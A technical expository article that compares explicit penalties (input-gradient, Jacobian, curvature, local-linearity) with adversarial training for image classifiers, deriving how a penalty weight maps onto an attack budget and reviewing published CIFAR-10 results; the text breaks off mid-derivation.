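# Fair comparisons between explicit penalties and adversarial training at matched strength

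## Penalties, adversarial training and the problem of comparing them

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. In a neural network, this function has many adjustable values, called weights and written together as θ. For an image x with correct label y, a loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the scores are from the correct label, and a training algorithm changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss over the training images. The usual loss, cross-entropy, turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The usual measure of success is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly.

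A network can be highly accurate on clean images and still be very fragile. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that the network misclassifies it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports results for a kind of network that misclassified about 1% of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. When each pixel was shifted by a quarter of the range from black to white, it misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Photographs need much smaller changes. The paper also reports that shifts no bigger than the smallest step in an 8-bit image file changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large classifier of the time.

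Their explanation uses a simple case in which a score is a weighted sum of n pixels, with weights of average size m. An attacker who shifts every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn. Each pixel changes only slightly, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels. Even the small colour images in CIFAR-10, the ten-class dataset that much of this research uses, contain 3,072 values each.

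A claim of robustness has to include the attack budget ε, which is the largest change allowed in a stated norm. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change in each pixel value to ε, while an ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to ε. The pixel scale also matters, because a budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 equals 8/255, or about 0.031, on the scale from 0 to 1. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper estimate of the true value, because a better attack may find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed.

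### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images and δ is the change to the image. The inner maximisation looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this worst loss is small. For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so an attack has to approximate the solution. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several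 smaller steps instead:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) )

In one such step, a forward and a backward pass through the network give the gradient at the current image. Each pixel then moves up or down by α, whichever raises the loss to first order. The projection Π moves any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 (out of 255) and seven steps of size α = 2, from a random starting point. After the last step, the training algorithm updates the weights using the attacked image and its original label.

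Their wide network reached a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at the same budget was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so the same network's robust accuracy varied by about ten points with the strength of the attack.

### Explicit penalties

An explicit penalty leaves the training images as they are and adds a term to the loss:

minimise over θ: E[ L(θ, x, y) + λ R(θ, x, y) ]

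R measures some property of the network that ought to be small, and the penalty weight λ sets how much this property counts against the ordinary loss. The main choices of R are these:

- The input-gradient penalty takes the norm, or squared norm, of ∇ₓL, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the pixels change.
- The Jacobian penalty of Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, takes the derivative of every network output with respect to every pixel and adds up the squares.
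- The cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, takes the difference between the gradients of two class scores, squares its length, and averages over all pairs of classes.
- The curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measures how much the input gradient itself changes between the image and a point close by.
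- Weight decay adds up the squares of all the weights and takes no account of the images.

Weight decay is the crudest of the explicit penalties. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, a large enough coefficient makes a network robust but greatly reduces its clean accuracy. The input-gradient penalty is mathematically the closest to adversarial training, so for small perturbation budgets a formula can convert ε into the penalty coefficient λ.

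The gradient penalty is also much older than adversarial training. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in 1991 as double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data and not to resist attackers. *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (Finlay and Oberman, 2019) describes the two passes of differentiation that give the method its name. The first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the second differentiates the size of that gradient with respect to the weights. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) revived the method as a defence. PGD adversarial training appeared in the same year, and it soon became the standard comparison for new penalties.

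### A difference of method or a difference of strength

Those measurements do not agree. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that their penalty raised robustness as much as adversarial training or more. Jakubovitz and Giryes reported that, under three attacks, the Jacobian penalty alone generally did better than adversarial training alone. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues objected that earlier gradient penalties either had produced little robustness on complex datasets or had not been tested extensively. Some of this disagreement comes from the attacks, since a penalty can cause gradient masking, where the gradients no longer lead an attack to the adversarial examples that exist. But some of it comes from the strengths at which the experimenters ran the two methods, and using better attacks does not remove that part.

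The difficulty is worst when the question is what the networks have learned. Suppose a researcher trains three networks of the same design. The ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. The penalty network, trained with a very small λ, has 94.8% and 2%. The adversarial network, trained at a budget of 8/255, has 84% and 47%. She then compares the activations of a middle layer, using a similarity score such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), and finds that the penalty network closely resembles the ordinary one while the adversarial network resembles neither. She cannot conclude that penalties leave a network's internal workings alone and adversarial training rebuilds them, because she changed both the method and the strength. Her penalty was so weak that it had hardly any effect, and a network trained adversarially at a budget of 0.1/255 might also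 have closely resembled the ordinary one.

Ross and Doshi-Velez seem to have compared a penalty on input gradients with adversarial training at unequal strengths. They tried a range of penalty weights and kept the one with the highest accuracy on FGSM examples made for other networks, provided that clean accuracy stayed at 97% or more of its normal level. For adversarial training they used FGSM at a single budget, 0.3. The two kinds of network failed on largely different attacked digits, and Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the methods work in qualitatively different ways. They may be right, but they also observed that their adversarially trained networks had input gradients about as large as those of undefended networks, whereas a stronger penalty made the gradients smaller. Judged by gradient size, they compared a fairly strong penalty with rather weak adversarial training. Mądry and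 colleagues also found in their experiments that FGSM training at large budgets gave no robustness against PGD, which is another reason for doubt.

### Five quantities that a comparison can hold equal

One remedy is to compare the two methods at equal strength, but "strength" has at least five meanings: the nominal setting, clean accuracy, robust accuracy, the average norm of the input gradient, and training effort. Finlay and Oberman published figures that show how much some of these diverge. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, some with seven-step PGD and some with a penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. They then attacked 1,000 test images with four attacks and counted the most successful attack on each image. The table shows their error rates converted to accuracies.

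| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 2/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| Adversarial, ε = 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

The paper describes adversarial training as slightly more robust than its best penalty networks, by about five percentage points, but the result depends on which networks are compared. The five-point gap, measured at 8/255, is between the network with λ = 1 and the one trained at ε = 2/255. Against the network trained at ε = 8/255, the gap is nearly 13 points, though that network also loses seven more points of clean accuracy.

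Nominal strength is the number that the experimenter sets before training, ε for adversarial training and λ for a penalty. Equal values of ε and λ are little evidence of equal strength. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues obtained good results from adversarial training at ε = 0.25, but a penalty on the absolute size of the first-layer weights was already too strong with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth as large, and training error stayed above 5%. They explain that such a penalty overestimates the damage an attacker can do, and that it continues to act on the weights after the network has become confident, when the effect of adversarial training can weaken. The meaning of λ also varies between papers. Ross and Doshi-Velez multiply the squared gradient norm by λ, while Finlay and Oberman multiply it by λ/2. Even a correct conversion would equalise only what goes into training, and the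 two methods can still produce networks with different accuracies and gradients.

Networks with equal clean accuracy can differ in robustness, because a network can classify unaltered images correctly however it behaves on slightly altered ones. The network trained at ε = 2/255 and the one with λ = 0.1 differ by 0.3 points in clean accuracy and by 16.5 points in robust accuracy at 8/255. The curvature penalty shows a similar pattern. For a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report 81.2% clean and 36.3% robust accuracy with the penalty, against 79.4% and 43.7% with adversarial training.

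Matching on robust accuracy fails in the other direction, because a network can get an attacked image wrong either by misclassifying the clean image or by changing a correct answer under attack, and robust accuracy does not distinguish the two. At a budget of 2/255, the network adversarially trained at 8/255 and the penalty network with λ = 0.1 differ by only two points in robust accuracy, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 images, but their clean accuracies differ by ten points. Their robust accuracies also agree only at that budget. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network scores 54.0% and the penalty network scores 29.6%.

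The average input-gradient norm measures sensitivity directly, but it describes the slope of the loss only at the image itself. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show why curvature also matters by treating the loss near an image as quadratic. In one dimension, with slope g and curvature ν, an attack that must raise the loss by c has to travel a distance r for which gr + ½νr² = c. If g and c are both 1, a network with no curvature breaks at a distance of 1 and a network with a curvature of 4 breaks at 0.5, although both have the same gradient at the image. The gradient norm also depends on the scale of the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, note that multiplying all the weights by a constant can change the cross-entropy, and with it the gradient of the loss, without changing any decision.

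However, the same authors found that networks with equal average gradient norms were almost equally vulnerable across several penalties and forms of adversarial training, so the measure is still useful. But they attacked with a budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255, and curvature matters more at larger budgets.

Finally, training effort can be measured in passes through the network or in hours. A seven-step attack adds seven passes to every weight update, whereas Finlay and Oberman's approximation of the gradient penalty adds one, so their penalty networks took about half as long to train as the adversarial ones. Matching the hours would therefore give the penalty network roughly twice as many epochs. Those extra epochs can affect the comparison, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still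 improve clean accuracy while severely damaging robustness.

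## Converting a penalty weight into an attack budget

Nominal matching means choosing the penalty weight λ from the attack budget ε by formula, before training starts. For the input-gradient penalty, the formula comes from treating the loss near an image as a straight slope. Let g stand for the input gradient ∇ₓL. For a small change δ to the image x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

The product g · δ multiplies each pixel's gradient by that pixel's change and adds up the results. With an ℓ∞ budget, the best change is the FGSM step, and each pixel i adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, for a total of ε‖g‖₁. With an ℓ2 budget, the best change points along g with length ε and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂.

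Suppose an image has only two pixels, with gradients 0.3 and −0.4, and ε is 0.1. The ℓ∞ attacker changes the pixels by +0.1 and −0.1 and gains 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07, which is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, 0.7. The ℓ2 attacker changes the pixels by +0.06 and −0.08 and gains 0.018 + 0.032 = 0.05, which is ε times the Euclidean length of the gradient, 0.5.

For an attack limited in the ℓp norm, ε multiplies the dual norm of the gradient, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the dual norm appears only because the attacker adapts each pixel's change to the gradient, so that all the contributions add up. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel. With 3,072 gradient components of equal size, a random change of ±ε in every pixel would typically move the loss about 55 times less than the attack does.

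Averaging over the training images gives

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ] ≈ E[ L(x) + ε‖g‖_q ]

The left side is the adversarial training objective, and the right side is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the dual norm of the input gradient. So to first order, adversarial training with budget ε is equivalent to a gradient penalty with weight λ = ε.

This holds for training on attacked images only, as Mądry and colleagues did. Goodfellow and colleagues instead averaged the clean loss and the attacked loss, and for this case Proposition 3 of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues gives a different weight:

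½[ L(x) + L(x + δ) ] ≈ ½[ 2L(x) + ε‖g‖_q ] = L(x) + (ε/2)‖g‖_q

When half of the loss comes from clean images, the penalty is half as strong, so λ = ε/2. More generally, λ = aε if attacked images carry a fraction a of the loss weight. A penalty with λ = 8/255 therefore matches training on attacked images alone at a budget of 8/255, or training on equally weighted clean and attacked images at 16/255.

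The rule applies to the loss gradient g, but not to the Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties, which act on the gradients of the class scores. For cross-entropy, g is a weighted sum of the differences between each wrong class's score gradient and the correct class's, where each weight is the probability the network gives that wrong class. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99.9%, the weights add up to only 0.001, so g is usually tiny even where the score gradients are large. The Jacobian and cross-Lipschitz penalties still penalize the score gradients at full strength on such an image.

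### Pixel units and norms

The equation λ = ε holds only if the gradient and the budget are in the same pixel units. Most training code normalises images by subtracting a mean from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation σ. In the new units, a change of ε becomes ε/σ and the gradient g becomes σg, because a unit step now covers σ on the old scale. The product ε‖g‖ stays the same, so a penalty computed from the gradient with respect to the normalised pixels needs λ = ε/σ to match a budget of ε on the scale from 0 to 1.

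Simon-Gabriel and colleagues normalised their data with σ ≈ 0.2 and report their training strengths in normalised units, so readers have to multiply them by 0.2 to compare them with ordinary pixel budgets. A pixel budget of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes about 0.157 in normalised units. Setting λ = 0.031 on normalised inputs makes the penalty five times too weak, equivalent to a budget of 1.6/255. If each colour channel has its own σ, the correct penalty multiplies each channel's gradients by ε divided by that channel's σ before adding them up. Averaging over a batch can cause a larger error. If a program differentiates the mean loss of 128 images, the gradients are 128 times smaller than if it differentiated each loss separately, and the penalty shrinks accordingly.

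Budgets in different norms need another conversion. If every one of d pixel values changes by ε∞, the ℓp norm of the whole change is

ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p)

For CIFAR-10, d = 3,072 and √d ≈ 55.4, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 corresponds to an ℓ2 budget of 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74. The ℓ2 figure grows with image size. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, √d grew eightfold, so the same change per pixel would have an ℓ2 length of 13.9.

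This scaling preserves the typical size of the change per pixel. It also preserves the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the Euclidean length of the image divided by that of the change, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that it could therefore correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. However, it does not preserve the set of allowed changes. An ℓ2 budget of 1.74 allows every change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows, and many others. For example, the attacker can turn one black pixel white, which changes three values by 1 and has a length of √3 ≈ 1.73.

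The conversion also doesn't preserve the increase in loss. To first order, the ℓ∞ attack raises the loss by ε∞‖g‖₁ and the rescaled ℓ2 attack raises it by ε∞√d‖g‖₂. These are equal only if every component of the gradient has the same magnitude. If only 31 of the 3,072 components are nonzero, and those are equal in magnitude, the ℓ2 attack raises the loss about ten times as much. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the ratio of the two gradient norms was almost the same under every training method for their small CIFAR-10 networks, so the conversion worked well there. It may work less well elsewhere. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) measured sparser input gradients in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, and a sparser gradient has a smaller ℓ1 norm for the same ℓ2 norm.

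### Squared penalties

Many experimenters penalise the squared norm, (λ/2)‖g‖², and for this penalty no single λ corresponds to a given budget. Training responds to how a penalty changes when the weights change. If an update alters ‖g‖ by a small amount Δ, the unsquared penalty ε‖g‖ changes by εΔ, and the squared penalty changes by λ‖g‖Δ. On an image x, the squared penalty therefore acts like an attack budget of

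ε(x) = λ‖g(x)‖

With λ = 0.1, the penalty acts like a budget of 0.03, a little under 8/255, on an image whose gradient has a norm of 0.3. On an image whose gradient has a norm of 3, it acts like a budget of 0.3, or about 77/255, almost a third of the pixel range. Lowering λ to 0.01 would bring the second image's budget close to 8/255 but reduce the first's to less than 1/255. The budgets also shrink during training because the penalty makes the gradients smaller. A researcher could adjust λ during training to keep the average of λ‖g‖ at ε, but individual images would still have different budgets.

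Finlay and Oberman derive the squared penalty from an attacker who may make a change v of any size but has ‖v‖²/(2c) subtracted from the resulting gain in loss, where c is a constant. To first order, a change of length r in the best direction yields a net gain of r‖g‖ − r²/(2c). This is largest at r = c‖g‖, where it equals (c/2)‖g‖². That maximum is the squared penalty with λ = c, and the attacker's best step has the length λ‖g‖ found above. This attacker makes larger changes to images where the loss is steeper, whereas adversarial training with PGD gives every image the same limit.

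Finlay and Oberman also allow for curvature. If C is the largest curvature of the loss and c is less than 1/C, the penalty weight becomes λ = c/(1 − cC), and the penalised loss is an upper bound on the attacked loss minus the attacker's cost. With c = 0.1 and C = 5, curvature doubles λ from 0.1 to 0.2. They note that users don't need to know c or C, since λ absorbs both. This is convenient for training, but it means nobody can work back from a tuned λ to the attack it represents. For the fixed budget, their paper gives the weight of the unsquared penalty as the reciprocal of the budget. This must be a mistake, because a larger budget would then give a weaker penalty.

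The squared penalty is also more sensitive to the pixel units. Normalising the pixels multiplies the squared gradient by σ², so with σ = 0.2 the same λ produces a penalty 25 times weaker, compared with five times for the unsquared norm.

### The linear case

For a linear classifier it is possible to calculate the attacked loss exactly and see how far the first-order rule is off. Let the classifier compute w · x + b and predict class +1 or −1 from the sign. The margin m = y(w · x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). A change δ moves the margin by y(w · δ), and the attacker can lower it by at most ε‖w‖_q. The exact attacked loss is therefore

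log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖_q)))

The attack subtracts ε‖w‖_q from the margin inside the loss, while the gradient penalty multiplies ε‖w‖_q by the slope of the loss at the clean margin and adds the result to the loss.

Suppose the margin is 2, ‖w‖₁ is 30 and the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255. The attack lowers the margin by 30 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.94, to 1.06, and the loss rises from 0.127 to 0.298. The penalty estimates this rise to first order. The slope of the logistic loss at a margin of 2 has magnitude 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.119, so ‖g‖₁ is 0.119 × 30 ≈ 3.58 and the penalty is 0.0314 × 3.58 ≈ 0.112. This gives a penalised loss of 0.239. The penalty is only about two thirds of the true rise of 0.171.

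The error always has this sign for a linear classifier with logistic loss. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so its graph lies above its tangent lines. The penalty follows the tangent at the clean margin, but the loss gets steeper as the attack lowers the margin. The size of the error depends on the image, as the following values for the same w and ε show.

| Clean margin | Clean loss | Exact attacked loss | First-order value | Share of the rise covered |
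|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.298 | 0.239 | 66% |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.271 | 1.164 | 81% |
| −3 | 3.049 | 3.960 | 3.945 | 98% |

The penalty is nearly exact for images the classifier gets badly wrong and least accurate for images it gets right with confidence. Raising λ to about 12/255 would give the right loss at a margin of 2, but the penalty would then overestimate the attack on misclassified images. No constant correction makes the two losses equal on every image.

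A penalty on the weights themselves, by contrast, overestimates the attacked loss. Adding ε‖w‖₁ to the clean loss at a margin of 2 gives 0.127 + 0.941 = 1.068, more than three times the attacked loss, because the penalty isn't scaled by the slope of the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this overestimate on MNIST.

### Curvature in deep networks

In a deep network the loss is not a convex function of the pixels, and the first-order value can be too high or too low. The next term in the approximation depends on the curvature:

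L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. If its largest eigenvalue is ν, then for a change of Euclidean length r, curvature adds at most ½νr² to the first-order rise in the loss. This bound grows with the square of the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the correspondence at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range, which allows a Euclidean length of up to 0.28 on CIFAR-10. A budget of 8/255 allows up to 1.74. Moving to the larger budget multiplies the first-order term by about 6 and the bound on the curvature term by about 39. Their good results at 0.5% are therefore weak evidence that λ = ε works at 8/255.

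A large curvature would do little harm if it lay away from the attack's direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the most curved direction at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after they fine-tuned the network on attacked images, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. So the steepest direction, which a first-order attack follows, is also one of the more strongly curved.

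They use this to bound the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If the loss has to rise by c before the network errs, then under the quadratic approximation this ℓ2 distance is at least

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

Replacing ‖g‖ in the same expression with the gradient's component along the most curved direction gives an upper bound. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with ‖g‖ = c = 1 and ν = 4, the lower bound equals the exact distance of 0.5. In many dimensions, the same values give an upper bound of 0.61 if the cosine between the gradient and the most curved direction is 0.43, and 0.52 if it is 0.90. In either case, an attacker needs little more than half the distance calculated from the gradient alone.

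Measuring curvature exactly at the image helps little, however. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Their class scores are therefore piecewise linear in the pixels, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, no matter how sharply the slope changes between pieces. The input gradient describes only the piece that contains the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead estimate curvature by comparing the gradients at two points a short distance apart.

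Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the failure of the straight-line approximation directly. Their local-linearity error is the largest gap, anywhere within the budget, between the true loss and its first-order value:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ |

An attack within the budget can therefore raise the loss by at most ε‖g‖_q + γ(ε, x). The first term is the gradient penalty at λ = ε, and γ bounds the loss increase that this penalty can miss. Computing γ takes no second derivatives, unlike estimating curvature, but it requires a search for the worst point within the budget. Qin and colleagues ran this search with 50 steps of PGD.

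They tracked γ at ε = 8/255 while training wide networks on CIFAR-10 with attacks of different lengths. With one or two PGD steps per update, γ reached the order of 10. A network that gives all ten classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3, so the first-order value was useless in these networks. With four or more steps, γ fell to the order of 0.1. So adversarial training, if strong enough, makes the loss nearly linear across the whole budget, even though its objective has no term for linearity.

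Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found similar evidence by attacking a network before and after adversarial fine-tuning, with a budget of 4/255. The ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under single-step FGSM and 0.2% under twenty steps of PGD, because the gradient at the image poorly predicted where the worst nearby point was. The fine-tuned network kept 61.0% and 56.9%, so one step was almost as effective as twenty.

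These measurements make the conversion more reliable in one direction than the other. The formula ε‖g‖ may describe the attacked loss of an adversarially trained network fairly well, but penalising ε‖g‖ will not necessarily produce such a network. The penalty favours a small slope at each training image, but the loss can still rise steeply a little further away. Adversarial training evaluates the loss at the attacked point, so it penalises that steep rise as well.

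Finlay and Oberman's way of computing their penalty reduces the problem somewhat. For the ℓ2 norm, they take a step of length h in the gradient's direction d and use ((L(x + hd) − L(x))/h)². On a quadratic loss, the quantity inside the square is the slope plus h/2 times the curvature along d. The approximation therefore also penalises some upward curvature, and penalises it more as h grows. Two experimenters who use the same λ but different step sizes are applying slightly different penalties.

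### Penalties on curvature and local linearity

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed their curvature penalty, CURE, to test whether the straightening accounts for the robustness. They took the direction z of the gradient's signs, scaled it to unit length, and penalised the change in the gradient over a step of size h:

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

The experiments fine-tuned an ordinary trained network for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The penalty was multiplied by 4 for a ResNet-18 and by 8 for a wider network. It does not include the attack budget ε, and no formula relates h or the multiplier to ε. Even a large gradient adds nothing to the penalty if it stays the same over the step.

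The wider network reached 83.1% clean accuracy and 41.4% robust accuracy at 8/255 under twenty steps of PGD, each a little over four points below the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the curvature penalty gave 28.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 12/255, against a published 33% for adversarial training. The eigenvalues of the penalised and adversarially fine-tuned networks were very similar. Reducing curvature therefore seems to explain much of what adversarial training achieves, though the penalty fell a few points short. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may have effects beyond second order, which would be a difference between the methods, or that they may not have found the best settings for their penalty, which would be only a difference in tuning.

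Later results support the second explanation at least in part. Qin and colleagues tested the published CURE network under a stronger attack and found a robust accuracy of 37.6%. They then trained their own version with a different learning-rate schedule and with softplus, a smooth activation function, in place of ReLU. It reached 45.4% under the same attack. These changes raised robust accuracy by nearly eight points, more than the original gap between the penalty and adversarial training.

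Their own method, the local linearity regulariser or LLR, trains on

L(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ* · g|

Here δ* is the change at which the straight-line approximation fails worst, and λ and μ are separate weights. The first added term makes the loss surface closer to linear, and the second reduces its slope. LLR is only partly an explicit penalty, because every update includes a search for δ* around the image. This search needs fewer steps than PGD's search for the highest loss. On ImageNet, a much larger photographic dataset, Qin and colleagues report training five times faster than with adversarial training.

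The following table gives their CIFAR-10 results for networks of the same design, all with softplus activations, at an attack budget of 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty on how much an attack changes the network's predictions. The weaker attack takes 20 gradient steps. The stronger one runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and succeeds if any of those attacks does.

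| Training | Clean accuracy | Weaker attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training is ahead of LLR by about 2.5 points under the weaker attack and behind it by about 2.3 under the stronger one. Both methods used ε = 8/255, so in one sense their nominal strengths were equal. But LLR also has λ and μ, which Qin and colleagues had to tune, so a shared ε does not fix the strength of the penalty. It does ensure that both methods cover the same neighbourhood of each image, which the plain gradient penalty cannot do.

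### An exact penalty for any budget

In one setting, adversarial training equals a penalised loss exactly, with no Taylor approximation. Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, build on this result, which they credit to earlier work. The result assumes two classes, labelled 0 and 1, and a classifier u that gives each input a value between 0 and 1. The loss is |u(x) − y|, where y is the label. The classifier is non-parametric, so u may be any measurable function and need not come from a neural network.

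The derivation takes only a few lines. For an input with label 0 the clean loss is u(x), and the attacker looks for the largest value of u within a distance of ε. The attacked loss is

u(x) + [ max u − u(x) ]

with the maximum taken over the allowed inputs. For an input with label 1 the clean loss is 1 − u(x), and the attacker looks for the smallest value of u. The attacked loss is then

1 − u(x) + [ u(x) − min u ]

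Averaging over the data gives the ordinary loss plus the average of the brackets. Dividing the brackets by ε and multiplying by it again turns this into

E|u(x) − y| + ε · TV_ε(u)

TV_ε, the nonlocal total variation of u, measures how much u can rise near inputs of class 0 and fall near inputs of class 1, per unit of distance. (For functions with jumps, the definition ignores sets of points with measure zero.) The penalty weight is exactly ε at every budget, so the exchange rate λ = ε still holds, but the quantity that the penalty measures changes.

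The difference is clearest for a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the decision boundary, so a gradient penalty evaluated at the data points would almost always be zero. For the same classifier, ε · TV_ε is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of an input it assigns to the other class. If the clean error is 10% and this penalty is 35%, the robust error is their sum, 45%.

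Bungert and Schmitt also give a dual form of this penalty, which expresses it as a maximum of simpler, linear expressions. Each expression corresponds to a rule that sends every input to a random point within a distance of ε, so it resembles a randomised attack. They prove that some rule attains the maximum for continuous functions that vanish at infinity, on a space whose closed and bounded subsets are compact. They also prove a version for bounded functions that may jump, on a separable metric space with a reference measure that covers both class distributions. There, a smaller set of functions replaces the rules, and usually none of them attains the maximum. The dual form could help with optimisation. The usual way of differentiating through an attack is justified only if there is a single worst point, which Bungert and Schmitt consider too strong an assumption for most real problems.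 For similar penalties in image denoising, a dual form has led to provably convergent algorithms, but they have not yet tested such an algorithm for adversarial training.

The gradient norm reappears as the budget shrinks to zero. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They minimise the sum of the average loss on n training examples, ε times the nonlocal total variation, and a weight-decay term. They let n and the number of hidden units grow while ε and the weight-decay coefficient go to zero. The budget must not shrink too fast; one permitted choice uses n hidden units and sets both ε and the coefficient to n^(−1/3). A subsequence of the resulting networks then approaches a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. If several classifiers achieve this loss, the limit is one of them that minimises the average dual norm of its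 input gradient plus a multiple of a measure of its complexity.

The theorem needs a bounded input domain, continuous class densities that are not both zero at any point, and a loss that cannot change arbitrarily fast, a condition cross-entropy satisfies. But the objective equals adversarial training only for the absolute loss, and Lunk and colleagues call the two loosely equivalent in other cases. Even for the absolute loss, their limit contains the gradient of the classifier's output rather than of its loss, so it is not quite the penalty that Finlay and Oberman or Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used. The theorem supports the general idea that adversarial training with very small budgets favours small gradients, but it gives no error estimate for setting λ = ε in a deep network at a budget of 8/255.

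### Adversarial and regularised dynamics

An exact formula for the objective does not describe how training proceeds. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) tracks training step by step for models whose prediction depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs. It assumes that the data come from a mixture of two Gaussians with compatible covariance matrices, that training uses each example only once, and that the input dimension is very large. Under these conditions, the random path of training stays close to a curve that can be calculated in advance.

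The comparison with regularisation concerns a narrower case, least-squares regression on data from a single Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Let r be the model's error on an example and w its weights. An ℓ2 attack can shift the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₂, so the attacked loss is

½(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = ½r² + ε|r|‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖²

The gradient of the clean loss with respect to the input is r times w, up to sign, so the middle term is exactly the gradient penalty with λ = ε. The first-order rule omits the last term, which in this model is ordinary weight decay with a coefficient of ε². The omitted term matters little while the errors are large, but it exceeds the gradient penalty once |r| falls below ½ε‖w‖.

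Sabelli then shows that adversarial training behaves like least squares with weight decay, also called ridge regression, except that the learning rate and the weight-decay coefficient both change during training. They depend on the ratio q between the length of the weights and the typical size of the error. With a = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, the learning rate is 1 + aεq times its nominal value, and the effective coefficient is

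λ_eff = (ε² + aε/q) / (1 + aεq)

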